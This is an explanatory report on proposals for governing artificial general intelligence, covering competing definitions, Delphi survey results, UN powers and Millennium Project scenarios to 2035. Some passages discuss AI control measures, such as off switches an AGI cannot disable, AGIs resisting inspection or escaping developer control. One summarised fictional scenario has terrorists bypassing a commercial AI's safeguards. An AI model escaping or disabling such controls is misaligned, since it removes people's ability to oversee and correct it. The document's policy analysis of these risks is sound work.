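# Proposals for the Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence in International Foresight Work

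## What AGI, foresight and UN action mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build it. Since the early 2020s, futures researchers, expert panels and international bodies have proposed ways for the world to govern it. The proposals range from a scientific panel that would only assess evidence to a treaty that would stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain. AGI has no worldwide regime like those for nuclear energy and civil aviation, and the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* gives that gap as one reason for acting now.

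The Millennium Project is a nonprofit futures-research network with more than seventy local groups worldwide. Its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, chaired the expert panel that reported on AGI in 2025 to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), a body of former Assembly presidents. The three definitions that matter most for the UN proposals differ, although Glenn contributed to all of them.

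### Three definitions of AGI

People have long disagreed about what AGI means. *AGI*, a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes a 1997 definition that grew out of work on international security. It describes AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. The usual definition now is a system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

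For a survey of experts on governing AGI, the Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) defines AGI as a system that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems. Given an objective, such a system might search databases, telephone people, and then rewrite its own code to gain an ability it lacked. The paper's category of narrow AI ranges from cancer-diagnosis tools to the generative models that answer questions and write software.

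The panel that reported to the Council of Presidents described AGI as systems able to equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. The Spanish edition of its report is UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025). Di Berardo (2025), announcing the report in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, worded the last phrase as "a broad range of tasks".

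The panel's own mandate was worded differently. The Council had commissioned the work in its 2024 Seoul Declaration, which the futurist David Wood quotes at length in his blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025). In the declaration, the former presidents used almost exactly the Millennium Project's definition, attributed it to "most AGI experts", and added that current AI lacked these abilities. The definition that opens the panel's report no longer includes self-editing.

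A year later, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a briefing to the same Council, Glenn (2026) made the comparison with humans the first of three stages and self-editing the second.

| Source | What a system must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| The Millennium Project, April 2024 | Learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems, at least as well as humans | In 3–5 years, according to many AGI experts |
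| UNCPGA, May 2025 | Equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks | Possibly this decade |
| Glenn, May 2026: early AGI | The same | Some say already |
| Glenn: mid AGI | Rewrite its own code, and recursively learn and improve itself | In 2–5 years |
| Glenn: later AGI | Pass into superintelligence beyond human control | No date |

An April 2024 estimate put self-editing AGI three to five years away, between 2027 and 2029. A May 2026 estimate put it two to five years away, between 2028 and 2031. The expected dates have therefore moved slightly later, while some people think AGI in the looser sense has already arrived.

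### A present-day coding agent under each definition

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a software project's files, change them, run the program, look at the errors and try again. The best-known measure of what such agents can do is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time of their successful attempts. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success.

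*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, and the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

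An agent with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in 27 hours. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who does not know the project, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models have struggled with tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

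Such an agent is arguably an AGI under the Council of Presidents report, but the answer depends on what "diverse" means. Someone who thinks that programming, optimisation and security research are diverse enough will say that AGI is here, while someone who also requires research judgment will say that it is not. Both can claim to have read the panel's definition correctly, because it does not list tasks or set a standard of human performance, such as that of an average adult or a specialist.

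The agent probably does not meet the Millennium Project's definition of AGI. It acts autonomously and works on problems it has not seen before. It also learns in a limited sense, by using what it finds during a task. But the model at its centre is a very large set of numbers that developers fix in training, and an agent working on a customer's software does not normally change them. It can rewrite the ordinary code around the model, such as its tools and stored instructions, which counts as editing its own code only if "its own" is read broadly.

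AI could also meet the test less literally, by helping to build its successor. METR looked for this inside the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even taken at face value, the finding describes a company whose staff and AI agents together produce the next model, and competent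 lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as a system improving itself.

On Glenn's scale, then, the agent is early AGI on a generous reading and falls short of mid AGI on a strict one. Glenn's briefing also includes a separate test for when to shut a system down, which Glenn credits to the chief executive of Microsoft AI. The system would have to improve itself recursively by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources, and act autonomously, all without human involvement. A coding agent in ordinary use clearly does only the last. A person still gives it the goal and pays for the computing.

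If a treaty banned operating an AGI without a licence, its definition of AGI would affect who needed one. Under the Council of Presidents report's definition, the leading AI companies might need licences for products already on sale as soon as the treaty took effect. Under the Millennium Project's wording, the same companies might need none, and they could easily stay outside the rule by having an employee approve every change to the training code, so that the system did not edit itself. Drafters who used Glenn's scale would have to specify a stage. A licensing requirement that started at early AGI could cover a lot of ordinary software, while one that started at mid AGI would begin when, by Glenn's own account, an unregulated system might be impossible to turn off.

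Arms-control treaties mostly avoid this problem by basing obligations on things an inspector can count, such as missiles or kilograms of plutonium. Some AI proposals similarly set limits in terms of compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run a model. Compute is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is only an indirect measure of what a system can do.

### Foresight, and how it differs from forecasting

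Most of the proposals come out of foresight, the structured study of possible futures to inform decisions now. Foresight differs from forecasting, in which someone names an event and a date, ideally with a probability, and the forecast can later be checked against what happened. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half and offered 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg's report *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis, another of the company's founders, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in *"It's Soon"*. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.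 Under Glenn's scheme, a coding agent can count as early AGI without passing any such test. The two founders give similar dates, but they are forecasting different events, because "Minimal AGI" is a lower bar than the AGI Hassabis describes.

A Delphi survey collects expert judgment without having the experts meet. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the method in the 1950s, partly to keep senior or talkative people from swaying the rest. In the traditional form, the organisers send out a questionnaire, summarise the answers without naming who gave them, and return the summary with a new questionnaire based on it. Participants whose answers are far from the middle may have to explain them. Opinions usually settle after a few rounds, and the participants either agree or can see why they disagree.

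The Millennium Project uses the Real-Time Delphi, a version of the method without rounds. Participants log in to an online questionnaire, read what others have written, and revise their own answers as often as they like until it closes. The survey on governing AGI stayed open for about six weeks at the end of 2023. This format is quicker than holding rounds and lets busy people take part, but early comments are displayed longest and may influence how later participants approach the questions.

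A Delphi survey can produce forecasts if the organisers ask for dates or probabilities, but the Millennium Project mostly asked participants to rate how important a rule would be or how effective an institution would be. Later events cannot directly confirm a rating for a UN agency that does not exist. Diplomats can use such ratings to see which designs informed people find promising, but the ratings' value depends heavily on who those people were.

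A scenario is a coherent story about how the future could unfold. Scenario writers choose a question and an end date, then identify important forces that are hard to predict, such as whether the United States and China cooperate. They write several stories in which those forces turn out differently. Planners then ask which decisions would make sense in all of the stories, and which early signs would show that one of them was coming true. The Millennium Project has commissioned five scenarios about AGI governance, which run to 2035 and range from failure to success.

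Scenario writers do not normally attach probabilities to their scenarios, but readers tend to supply their own. In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a bare one, although adding details cannot make a story more likely. A vivid account of an AGI treaty signed in 2031 is therefore not evidence that anyone will sign one, but it can reveal a step that the treaty's supporters had forgotten.

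### What UN bodies can and cannot do

Foresight studies often end by calling on "the UN" to act, but the UN's organs have very different powers. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can discuss and make recommendations on almost any subject. Its resolutions do not bind states, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. A majority of members can request a special session, which devotes several days to one subject but gives the Assembly no extra powers. Recommendations can still lead to binding law. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a non-binding resolution, and states turned most of it into two binding treaties, which took effect 28 years later, in 1976. All of the timelines above are shorter than that.

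The Security Council can make binding decisions, which all members agree to carry out under the UN Charter. Where it finds a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It has occasionally set general rules too, as in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. In principle it could do something similar for AGI. However, a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, are both permanent members, so the Council will not impose a rule on AGI that either of them firmly opposes.

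A treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003. Negotiators sometimes make joining easier with a framework convention, which sets general aims and institutions and leaves the detailed duties to later protocols. States can then join the convention without joining the protocols. The United States ratified the UN's climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the emission targets.

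An international agency needs a founding document, either a treaty or a resolution, and the choice largely determines what the agency can do. The General Assembly created the UN Industrial Development Organization by resolution in 1966, and the organization became a separate agency in 1985, after enough states had ratified a treaty as its constitution. A resolution is a much quicker way to get an office, a budget and a staff, but it cannot give the staff the right to enter a data centre in a country that objects.

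As for the Council of Presidents, it holds none of these powers. Its members once chaired the Assembly and can now only advise it.

So far governments have preferred the weaker instruments for AI. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that companies and civil society take part in many of the international meetings, but that states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and the follow-up. He also finds that what states agree is soft law (commitments without legal force). One exception is a binding convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than AGI.

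Would-be founders of an AI institution seldom start from nothing. Natorski cites a study by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that maps 47 proposals, and four existing bodies turn up again and again as models in this field:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material from peaceful uses to weapons.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards that national authorities apply when they license pilots and certify aircraft.
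- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research for governments and makes no rules.
- CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states share the cost and use of machines that few could afford alone.

These models require very different things of governments. Countries could set up an IPCC for AI by resolution, and its scientists could work for years without agreeing on what AGI is. A laboratory like CERN needs members willing to pay and, for AI, to share what they build. A body like ICAO or the IAEA needs a treaty, national authorities with the legal power to refuse a licence or admit an inspector, and a definition of AGI precise enough for those authorities to apply to a particular machine.

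## The Millennium Project's expert survey on governing AGI

The Millennium Project's plan for governing AGI resembles the way the world governs civil aviation. National authorities would license AGI systems, and a UN agency would certify the authorities' licensing procedures. The project worked on the plan in two phases. It collected the views of 55 AI leaders in 2023, and at the end of that year it asked a larger, more varied panel to rate 41 possible rules and five kinds of global institution.

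Much of the design predates the panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper by Glenn that the European Commission had contracted for its research planning, had already proposed licences, continuous audits and an automatic off switch, and assessed seven possible institutions. Glenn thought that a body like the IAEA would be easy to understand but probably too static, and that the IPCC's approach had not led to a system for governing climate change. He thought the most effective option could be a "TransInstitution", a new kind of body in which governments, companies, universities and civil society would all take part, though he expected it to be the hardest to set up.

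### The views of 55 AI leaders

A Millennium Project steering committee wrote 22 questions, ranging from how AGI might emerge to what enforcement powers a UN convention on it would need. It then chose 55 people, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the 55 worked for the UN, one wrote science fiction, and six are anonymous. The project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) presents their views question by question.

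The project interviewed some of the 55 experts, received written answers from others, and took the views of the rest from their online statements. Neither the report's introduction nor its list of experts gives the number in each group, so readers cannot tell how many experts answered questions. The list identifies online sources only for Altman, whose views came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. Some other passages also read like quotations from elsewhere. For example, under a question about keeping criminals and terrorists from using AGI, the report gives Musk's view that a regulator should watch AI companies so that they do not cut corners.

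The project's publicity has become less careful about this over time. In August 2023, The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023) accurately described a mixture of interviews and "collected insights". Two years later, the project's South Asian network published a press release for Glenn's book, SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), which described Musk, Altman and Gates as responding to the 22 questions. The Millennium Project (2026) referred to "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers" when it announced a combined edition of the whole study in August 2026, although the project's own list indicates that Altman was not interviewed.

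The 2023 report includes an answer from ChatGPT alongside those from human contributors. Asked how to correct AGI behaviour that the designers had not foreseen, ChatGPT recommended a continuous audit and a pause command. Its answer closely follows Glenn's earlier paper, including the warning that repeated patches could build up and create their own anomalies, presumably because someone had put Glenn's wording into the prompt.

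The human contributors disagreed widely. David Kelley of the AGI Laboratory wanted to remove all regulation of AI. A retired OECD official wanted enforcement powers to include the right to invade a country building a doomsday device. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio favoured independent audits and bans on AI with unacceptable risks, as in the drug and nuclear industries. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted auditors to look at how people use AI, because restricting research could hold back work on AI safety. At this stage, the project wanted a full list of issues for writing a questionnaire and was not seeking agreement.

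The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute paid for this phase. The institute, a nonprofit, had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two of its people, Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, were among the 55.

### Who answered the Real-Time Delphi

For Phase 2, the project wanted politicians, diplomats, international lawyers and ethicists as well as AI experts. Its local groups, which it calls nodes, did much of the recruiting. The Real-Time Delphi ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023.

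The reported turnout figures are inconsistent. According to The Millennium Project, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, 229 gave at least one answer, and 113 gave none, but the last two figures total 342, four more than signed in. Later pages, including The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), put the number at 335 and count them all as survey participants. The book's publicity says the panel came from 47 countries, not 65. The 2024 report's list of participants also covers 47 countries, so the larger figure probably includes the countries of people who signed in without answering.

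Between 179 and 190 people rated each of the five global institutions, and these smaller numbers are more useful for judging the results. The report does not give the number who rated each of the 41 rules.

The participants included a former energy minister of Chile, a retired NASA scientist, officials, professors, many consultants and two science-fiction authors. Only five people appear by name on the lists for both phases, including Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley. About 39% of participants came from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men.

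The list of participants reflects recruitment through a network. Twelve were in Sofia, Bulgaria, compared with four in all of Africa, and five worked for the same Basque company. Four of the nine members of the project's AGI team, including Glenn, also took part in the survey they had helped to prepare. None of this is improper, since Delphi organisers choose people for their knowledge rather than at random, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the percentages.

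### From audit to inspection

The questionnaire presented the 41 rules in six groups, and the report turned them into recommendations for developers, governments, users and the UN. Put in order, they describe roughly how a governance system would work. Suppose a Canadian company has built an AGI to manage hospitals.

1. **Developer audit.** The company has to prove to an independent auditor that the AGI is safe and follows agreed international principles, such as those of UNESCO. The auditor also checks the training material for bias. The AGI needs an off switch that it cannot disable, and software that pauses it when it does something its designers did not anticipate.
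2. **National licence.** A Canadian agency decides whether to license the AGI on the basis of the audit. It also checks the company's security and the vetting of its staff. Canadian law has to settle who is liable for harm.
3. **UN certification.** A UN agency examines how Canada issues licences and certifies the procedure if it meets the international standard.
4. **Continuous audit.** Narrow AI software inside the AGI checks its behaviour in real time and reports to the national authorities, which are linked to the UN agency. The hospitals keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, from which investigators can reconstruct a decision.
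5. **Unannounced inspection.** Authorised outsiders test the AGI without warning to see whether it still meets the terms of its licence. The UN agency can also examine its code at random, under rules that protect the company's trade secrets.

For serious repeat offenders, governments and the UN agency could intercept deliveries of chips and restrict electricity.

The report is inconsistent about the third step. In most of the report, the UN certifies national procedures, but in one recommendation it certifies "a national license". If the UN agency certified procedures, it would assess governments, as ICAO does when it audits how well countries oversee aviation. Certifying licences would make the agency much larger and more powerful, because it would need enough engineers to judge every AGI in the world and could block a product that a government had approved.

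The continuous audit is the most unusual part of the plan. Glenn reasoned that an AGI could rewrite its own code at any time, so a yearly audit, like that of a company's accounts, might be out of date the next day. The auditing software would have to stay attached to the AGI and evolve with it. This argument depends on the Millennium Project's definition of AGI. Developers of today's coding agents normally stop changing the underlying model before they release it, so an auditor could test each new version and catch most of the important changes. An embedded auditor would mainly be useful for monitoring how customers used these systems.

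Participants found practical problems at almost every step. Several thought that nobody could prove an AI's alignment, meaning that its goals match human values, since people cannot prove this even about one another. One suggested replacing the general proof of safety with formal proof that the AGI would not cross a few "red lines", such as copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Another pointed out that the training material might run to trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too many to audit. Some worried that suddenly switching off an AGI that ran a hospital or a power grid could kill people. An attacker could also trigger the off switch. One participant suggested switching off the AGI in modules, which would probably help in a hospital but would require developers to build the system that way from the start.

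The plan also has two large gaps. It covers only nonmilitary AGI, although one participant expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research. And Glenn's paper placed licensing before public use rather than before creation, so an AGI could escape its developer's control in the laboratory before any audit. Glenn asked in the paper how anyone could verify that a developer was following the rules before the audit, whether inspectors could examine an AGI that resisted inspection, and whether an off switch for an AGI was possible. Phase 2 collected opinions on how important such features were, but did not test whether engineers could build them.

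### How participants rated the rules

For each rule, the project reported the share of participants who gave it a 9 or a 10, the two highest scores. The table shows some of these results.

| Rule or feature | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off switch | 75% |
| An AGI identifies itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
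| Developers prove safety in the initial audit | 57% |
| AGI governance requires compliance with a possible UN convention | 57% |
| Authorised third parties carry out unscheduled inspections | 47% |
| The UN certifies licensing procedures that include continuous audits | 44% |
| The system includes national licensing procedures | 39% |
| Embedded software audits every AGI in real time | 29% |
| The UN agency learns from the verification of arms-control treaties | 28% |

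Participants supported limits on what an AGI could do much more strongly than the procedures for enforcing them. An off switch appeals to almost everyone, including people who distrust the UN. The licensing procedure and the embedded audit, which are central to the plan, received much less support.

A low figure here does not necessarily mean that participants opposed a rule, because someone who gave it an 8 counts the same as someone who gave it a 1. The written comments also show that some scores were about importance and others about feasibility, and that at least one was partly tactical. One participant liked the idea of governance software inside every AGI but gave it only a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. The same person gave a 10 to monitoring for signs of superintelligence, mostly because a high score would make people more likely to discuss the subject.

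The ratings also had little influence on which proposals the project recommended. Its executive summary includes the embedded audit and the study of arms-control treaties along with the off switch. It even keeps the suggestion that an AGI should have a "compassionate capability", which 29% rated 9 or 10 and which one participant criticised for treating software as a person.

### Five models of global governance

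Participants then rated how effective five global arrangements would be, from very high to very low.

The questionnaire described five models for governing AGI. The first was a version of Glenn's TransInstitution in which a set of narrow AIs would each carry out one governance task and report to the people in the body and in national agencies. The second had a UN agency for AGI as the main organisation but gave some of its work to the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme. In the third, AGI would emerge from the work of many developers and, like the internet, would have no owner. The questionnaire's example was SingularityNET, a network of AI developers whose chief executive, Ben Goertzel, was one of the 55 leaders in Phase 1. The fourth would put all the most powerful AI chips in a few computing centres under international supervision,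 and a treaty would give its members equal rights to use them. The fifth was a UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI.

| Model | Very high or high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder body working with narrow AIs | 90 (51%) | 54 | 35 | 179 |
| UN AGI agency working with other agencies | 85 (47%) | 54 | 45 | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 84 (45%) | 57 | 46 | 187 |
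| Top chips in supervised centres | 75 (42%) | 41 | 64 | 180 |
| UN agency with two divisions | 78 (41%) | 63 | 49 | 190 |

The percentages are the project's own. The top two are slightly too high, because the project seems to have rounded the "very high" and "high" shares before adding them. The correct figures are 50.3% (90 of 179) and 46.2% (85 of 184).

The project listed the models in this order, but participants rated each one separately and did not have to choose between them, so the stakeholder body was not the winner of a vote. The models also overlap. For example, a UN agency could also run the chip centres.

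The ranking depends partly on whether unfavourable ratings are counted. The supervised chip centres had 75 favourable ratings and 64 unfavourable ones, a margin of 11, while the stakeholder body had 90 and 35, a margin of 55. The headline figures of 42% and 51% understate this gap because they omit the unfavourable ratings. The agency with two divisions had a margin of 29, so ranking by margin would move it ahead of the chip centres, which would come last.

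Chance could also explain most of the gaps. If the participants were a random sample of a larger group of experts, a share near 50% from about 180 people would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points either way, and the difference between two such shares would have a margin of about 10 points. The stakeholder body leads the chip centres by 8.6 points and the two-division agency by 9.2, so even the largest gap in the table is within that margin. This calculation treats each model's raters as a separate group, although many people rated all five. Comparing each person's own ratings would probably be more precise, but the report does not include individual responses.

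The sample was not random. People took part because someone in the project's network invited them and the subject interested them enough to log in. A margin of error does not account for that, and a larger survey recruited in the same way would have the same problem. The UN agency would have come first if eight people, fewer than the number who took part from Sofia, had rated the stakeholder body "50/50" instead of "high".

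About 36% of raters thought the chip centres would be ineffective, compared with 20% for the stakeholder body. This 16-point gap is well outside the margin of error, so it can be taken more seriously than the other differences, at least as a description of this group. The raters' comments may help explain it. Critics expected the centres to strip companies of their profits, require governments to hand over secret capabilities, and become an irresistible target for hackers. Supporters compared chips to enriched uranium, as the ingredient that inspectors can control.

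The 45% for decentralised AGI is particularly hard to interpret. Several participants wrote that decentralised AGI would happen anyway, so they may have been rating how likely it was instead of how well it would work. One participant called it chaos, "but so is the internet". Another replied that the internet has owners and that the comparison was dangerous.

The Delphi's written arguments are arguably more useful than its scores, and the study is best not read as a measure of the weight of expert opinion. David Wood, a member of the project's AGI team, ran a related survey that drew on the study's interim findings. That survey was also not meant to measure the weight of opinion, even among experts, according to its introduction in Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*.

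### Objections and replies

Many participants thought existing international bodies were too slow for AGI. They described the UN and its agencies as bureaucratic and politicised, with too many competing aims. Goertzel had made a similar point in Phase 1, calling it "kind of hopeless" to expect governments to keep up with AI. He thought agreements among companies and laboratories could adapt faster, though he expected companies to break them. Defenders of the UN replied that a worldwide agreement was not feasible anywhere else, and that governments might trust a UN agency more than the alternatives. Others wanted the UN to decide by majority vote, without vetoes, and to make rules that expired after a set time.

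Glenn proposed starting work on governance early. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) estimated that it would take about ten years to negotiate agreements, design a governance system and begin to run it. Glenn also used this estimate to reassure people who feared that early rules would stifle AGI, since the rules would come too late to block its early development. At the time, he expected AGI itself to take about ten years. By April 2024, the project was reporting that many experts expected AGI in three to five years. If they were right, the plan would be too slow, because the rules would arrive years after AGI.

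National licensing could begin without waiting for a treaty. The Millennium Project's *AGI Background* (June 2024), a one-page briefing, called for draft text to authorise a national licensing system and for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to prepare simulations for testing an AGI's safety before it is licensed. At the UN, the project asked only for a General Assembly resolution to set up a "group of the willing" to draft a convention with separate sections on narrow AI and AGI.

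Weak enforcement was another common complaint. Participants pointed to land mines, drugs, nuclear proliferation and broken promises on greenhouse gases, and one added that inspectors could at least see most of those things. Some proposed sanctions or an international court, while others preferred rewards. Developers who volunteered for monitoring could get early access to the best chips and research, and investors and company boards could come to insist on a respected international certificate. Rewards might work well on a company that wants customers, but they would have much less effect on a government that wants AGI for military use, which the plan does not cover.

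The Phase 1 experts had discussed force in more depth. The retired OECD official thought that even one uncontrolled superintelligence could cause human extinction, so enforcement had to be nearly perfect, with invasion as a last resort. Goertzel agreed that controlling AGI worldwide would take extreme measures, which he compared to George Orwell's *1984*, but concluded that nobody should try. The two disagreed mainly about how likely extinction was. Bengio was more hopeful about agreement without force, because the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated nuclear treaties during the Cold War.

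The hardest objection to answer seems to be that inspectors might never find a secret AGI. Lambert Hogenhout, a data and technology official at the UN Secretariat, contrasted AI with nuclear energy, which requires rare materials and specialised equipment. AI researchers publish their methods, and many people can get the hardware. One Delphi participant argued that anyone with a powerful gaming computer could already develop AI systems and could eventually develop an AGI.

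Most of the replies relied on hardware. Russell wanted chips that would refuse to run code without a safety certificate. Tallinn favoured a limit on the number of operations a developer could use, because auditors could measure it. Others suggested tracking chip sales and electricity use. Wood, reviewing Glenn's book in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025), added that small laboratories were unlikely to have the computing power to reach a dangerous new level first. This argument holds as long as the most capable systems need enormous data centres. Goertzel expected the computing needed for a given level of intelligence to keep falling, and one Delphi participant urged governments to bring developers into a monitoring scheme before better algorithms made advanced chips unnecessary. Tracking hardware could therefore give governments some time, but nobody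 in the study could say how much.

Some respondents worried more that a working system would entrench or concentrate power. A contributor from the Russian Academy of Science warned that global rules could quietly lock in the lead of whichever country was ahead. Goertzel expected large companies to capture the regulators and shut out their rivals. The retired OECD official, despite wanting such strong powers, worried that someone could take over the whole regime and use it for tyranny, and proposed limiting its mandate strictly to preventing extinction and leaving everything else to national governments. The Delphi plan is much broader. Its rules also cover deepfakes, psychological manipulation, changes to historical records and the "commoditization" of individuals, so the UN agency would have a say in many matters that have little to do with human survival.

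### What the 2025 book added

Glenn's book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in August 2025, presents the study in one volume and does not include a new survey. The first part contains the views of the 55 leaders, and the second contains the Delphi ratings and comments.

Glenn lists the additions in *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. In one, Anthropic's AI model Claude answers the same 22 questions as the experts, so that readers can compare. Another is a long scenario in which AGI turns out well and frees people from having to earn a living. Glenn had published a scenario with the same name in 2020, as part of a study on work and technology. The final part has Glenn's conclusions, including how a UN agency for AGI might be organised and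 managed, and the questions he considers unsettled, such as energy, the concentration of power and how reliably developers can align an AGI.

The book does not try to resolve its contributors' disagreements. Wood, a friend of Glenn's who helped write the 22 questions and conducted some of the interviews, praised it warmly but noted that it contains many contradictory suggestions. By then Glenn had also chaired the expert panel for the Council of Presidents. Five authors, including Wood, went on to write the study's third phase, the scenarios to 2035. Since the interviews, Wood had come to think that pausing the development of self-improving AGI was more urgent than working out how to govern it.

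## Scenario studies of how AGI governance could turn out

The Delphi participants rated rules one at a time, without considering how the rules would fare together through elections, wars and commercial rivalry. The Millennium Project addressed this in the third phase of its study, in which five authors each wrote a scenario running to 2035. The plan was to base the scenarios on the first two phases and distribute the results widely (Finland Futures Research Centre, 2023). First drafts existed by July 2024 (The Millennium Project, 2024), so the authors began before most of the recent progress in AI. The scenarios later went to peer review, and The Millennium Project released them on 15 August 2026 in the 169-page edition of the whole study.

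### The Millennium Project's scenarios to 2035

All five authors had ties to the project. Jerome Glenn runs it. When the drafting began, Mariana Todorova, Bulgaria's AI representative to UNESCO, chaired the Bulgarian node, José Cordeiro chaired the Venezuelan one, and David Wood co-chaired the British one. Ben Goertzel, a Phase 1 contributor, wrote the foreword to Glenn's book.

Wood's scenario is very probably the one in his *Dateline* (2024), which he posted on his blog a few weeks before the project announced the drafts. He does not mention the study there, but the story is about AI governance, ends on 1 January 2036 and illustrates complete failure. The narrator is an isolated AI that has outlived humanity.

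Wood starts from real disasters. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, built partly from a stolen American surveillance tool, hit as many as 300,000 computers in 150 countries. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software forced their noses down and the pilots could not regain control. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill huge numbers of people in the 1990s but lacked the skill. Wood assumes that AI will supply such skill, and that governments will keep excusing each disaster instead of changing course.

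The turning point is a grand UN assembly on AI in spring 2025. Delegates declare their support for justice, diversity and jobs, but hardly discuss the next generation of AI. This suits the "accelerationists", who want superintelligence as soon as possible and have quietly encouraged the distraction. Governments agree only to token human oversight of AI connected to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

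In this scenario, an informal "global coalition for safe superintelligence" fails. It persuades politicians to pledge that AI will never have sole control of dangerous weapons, that an independent licensing body should audit advanced systems before release, and that work on remote off switches will continue, but few of the politicians mean it. The fastest developers work in secret outside the coalition and have far more money.

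In 2028, terrorists bypass the safeguards of a commercial AI and use it to design a virus meant to kill only people who wear smartwatches. Nearly a billion people die. In July 2029, a sect that believes God speaks to it through an AI almost starts a nuclear war. An AI built by a foreign state-sponsored organisation hacks into the sect's system and stops it, but most people dismiss the warning because they distrust the hackers' country. The accelerationists conclude that they should go faster. In the 2030s, climate disasters lead to quarrels over geoengineering, then to a targeted virus, then to malware. The malware sets off nuclear weapons that depended on buggy AI in ways nobody had understood.

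In Wood's scenario, humanity dies in an accident involving ordinary military software, after ten years of political failure. Wood writes that the first superintelligences had alien motives, but he does not describe one deciding to kill everybody.

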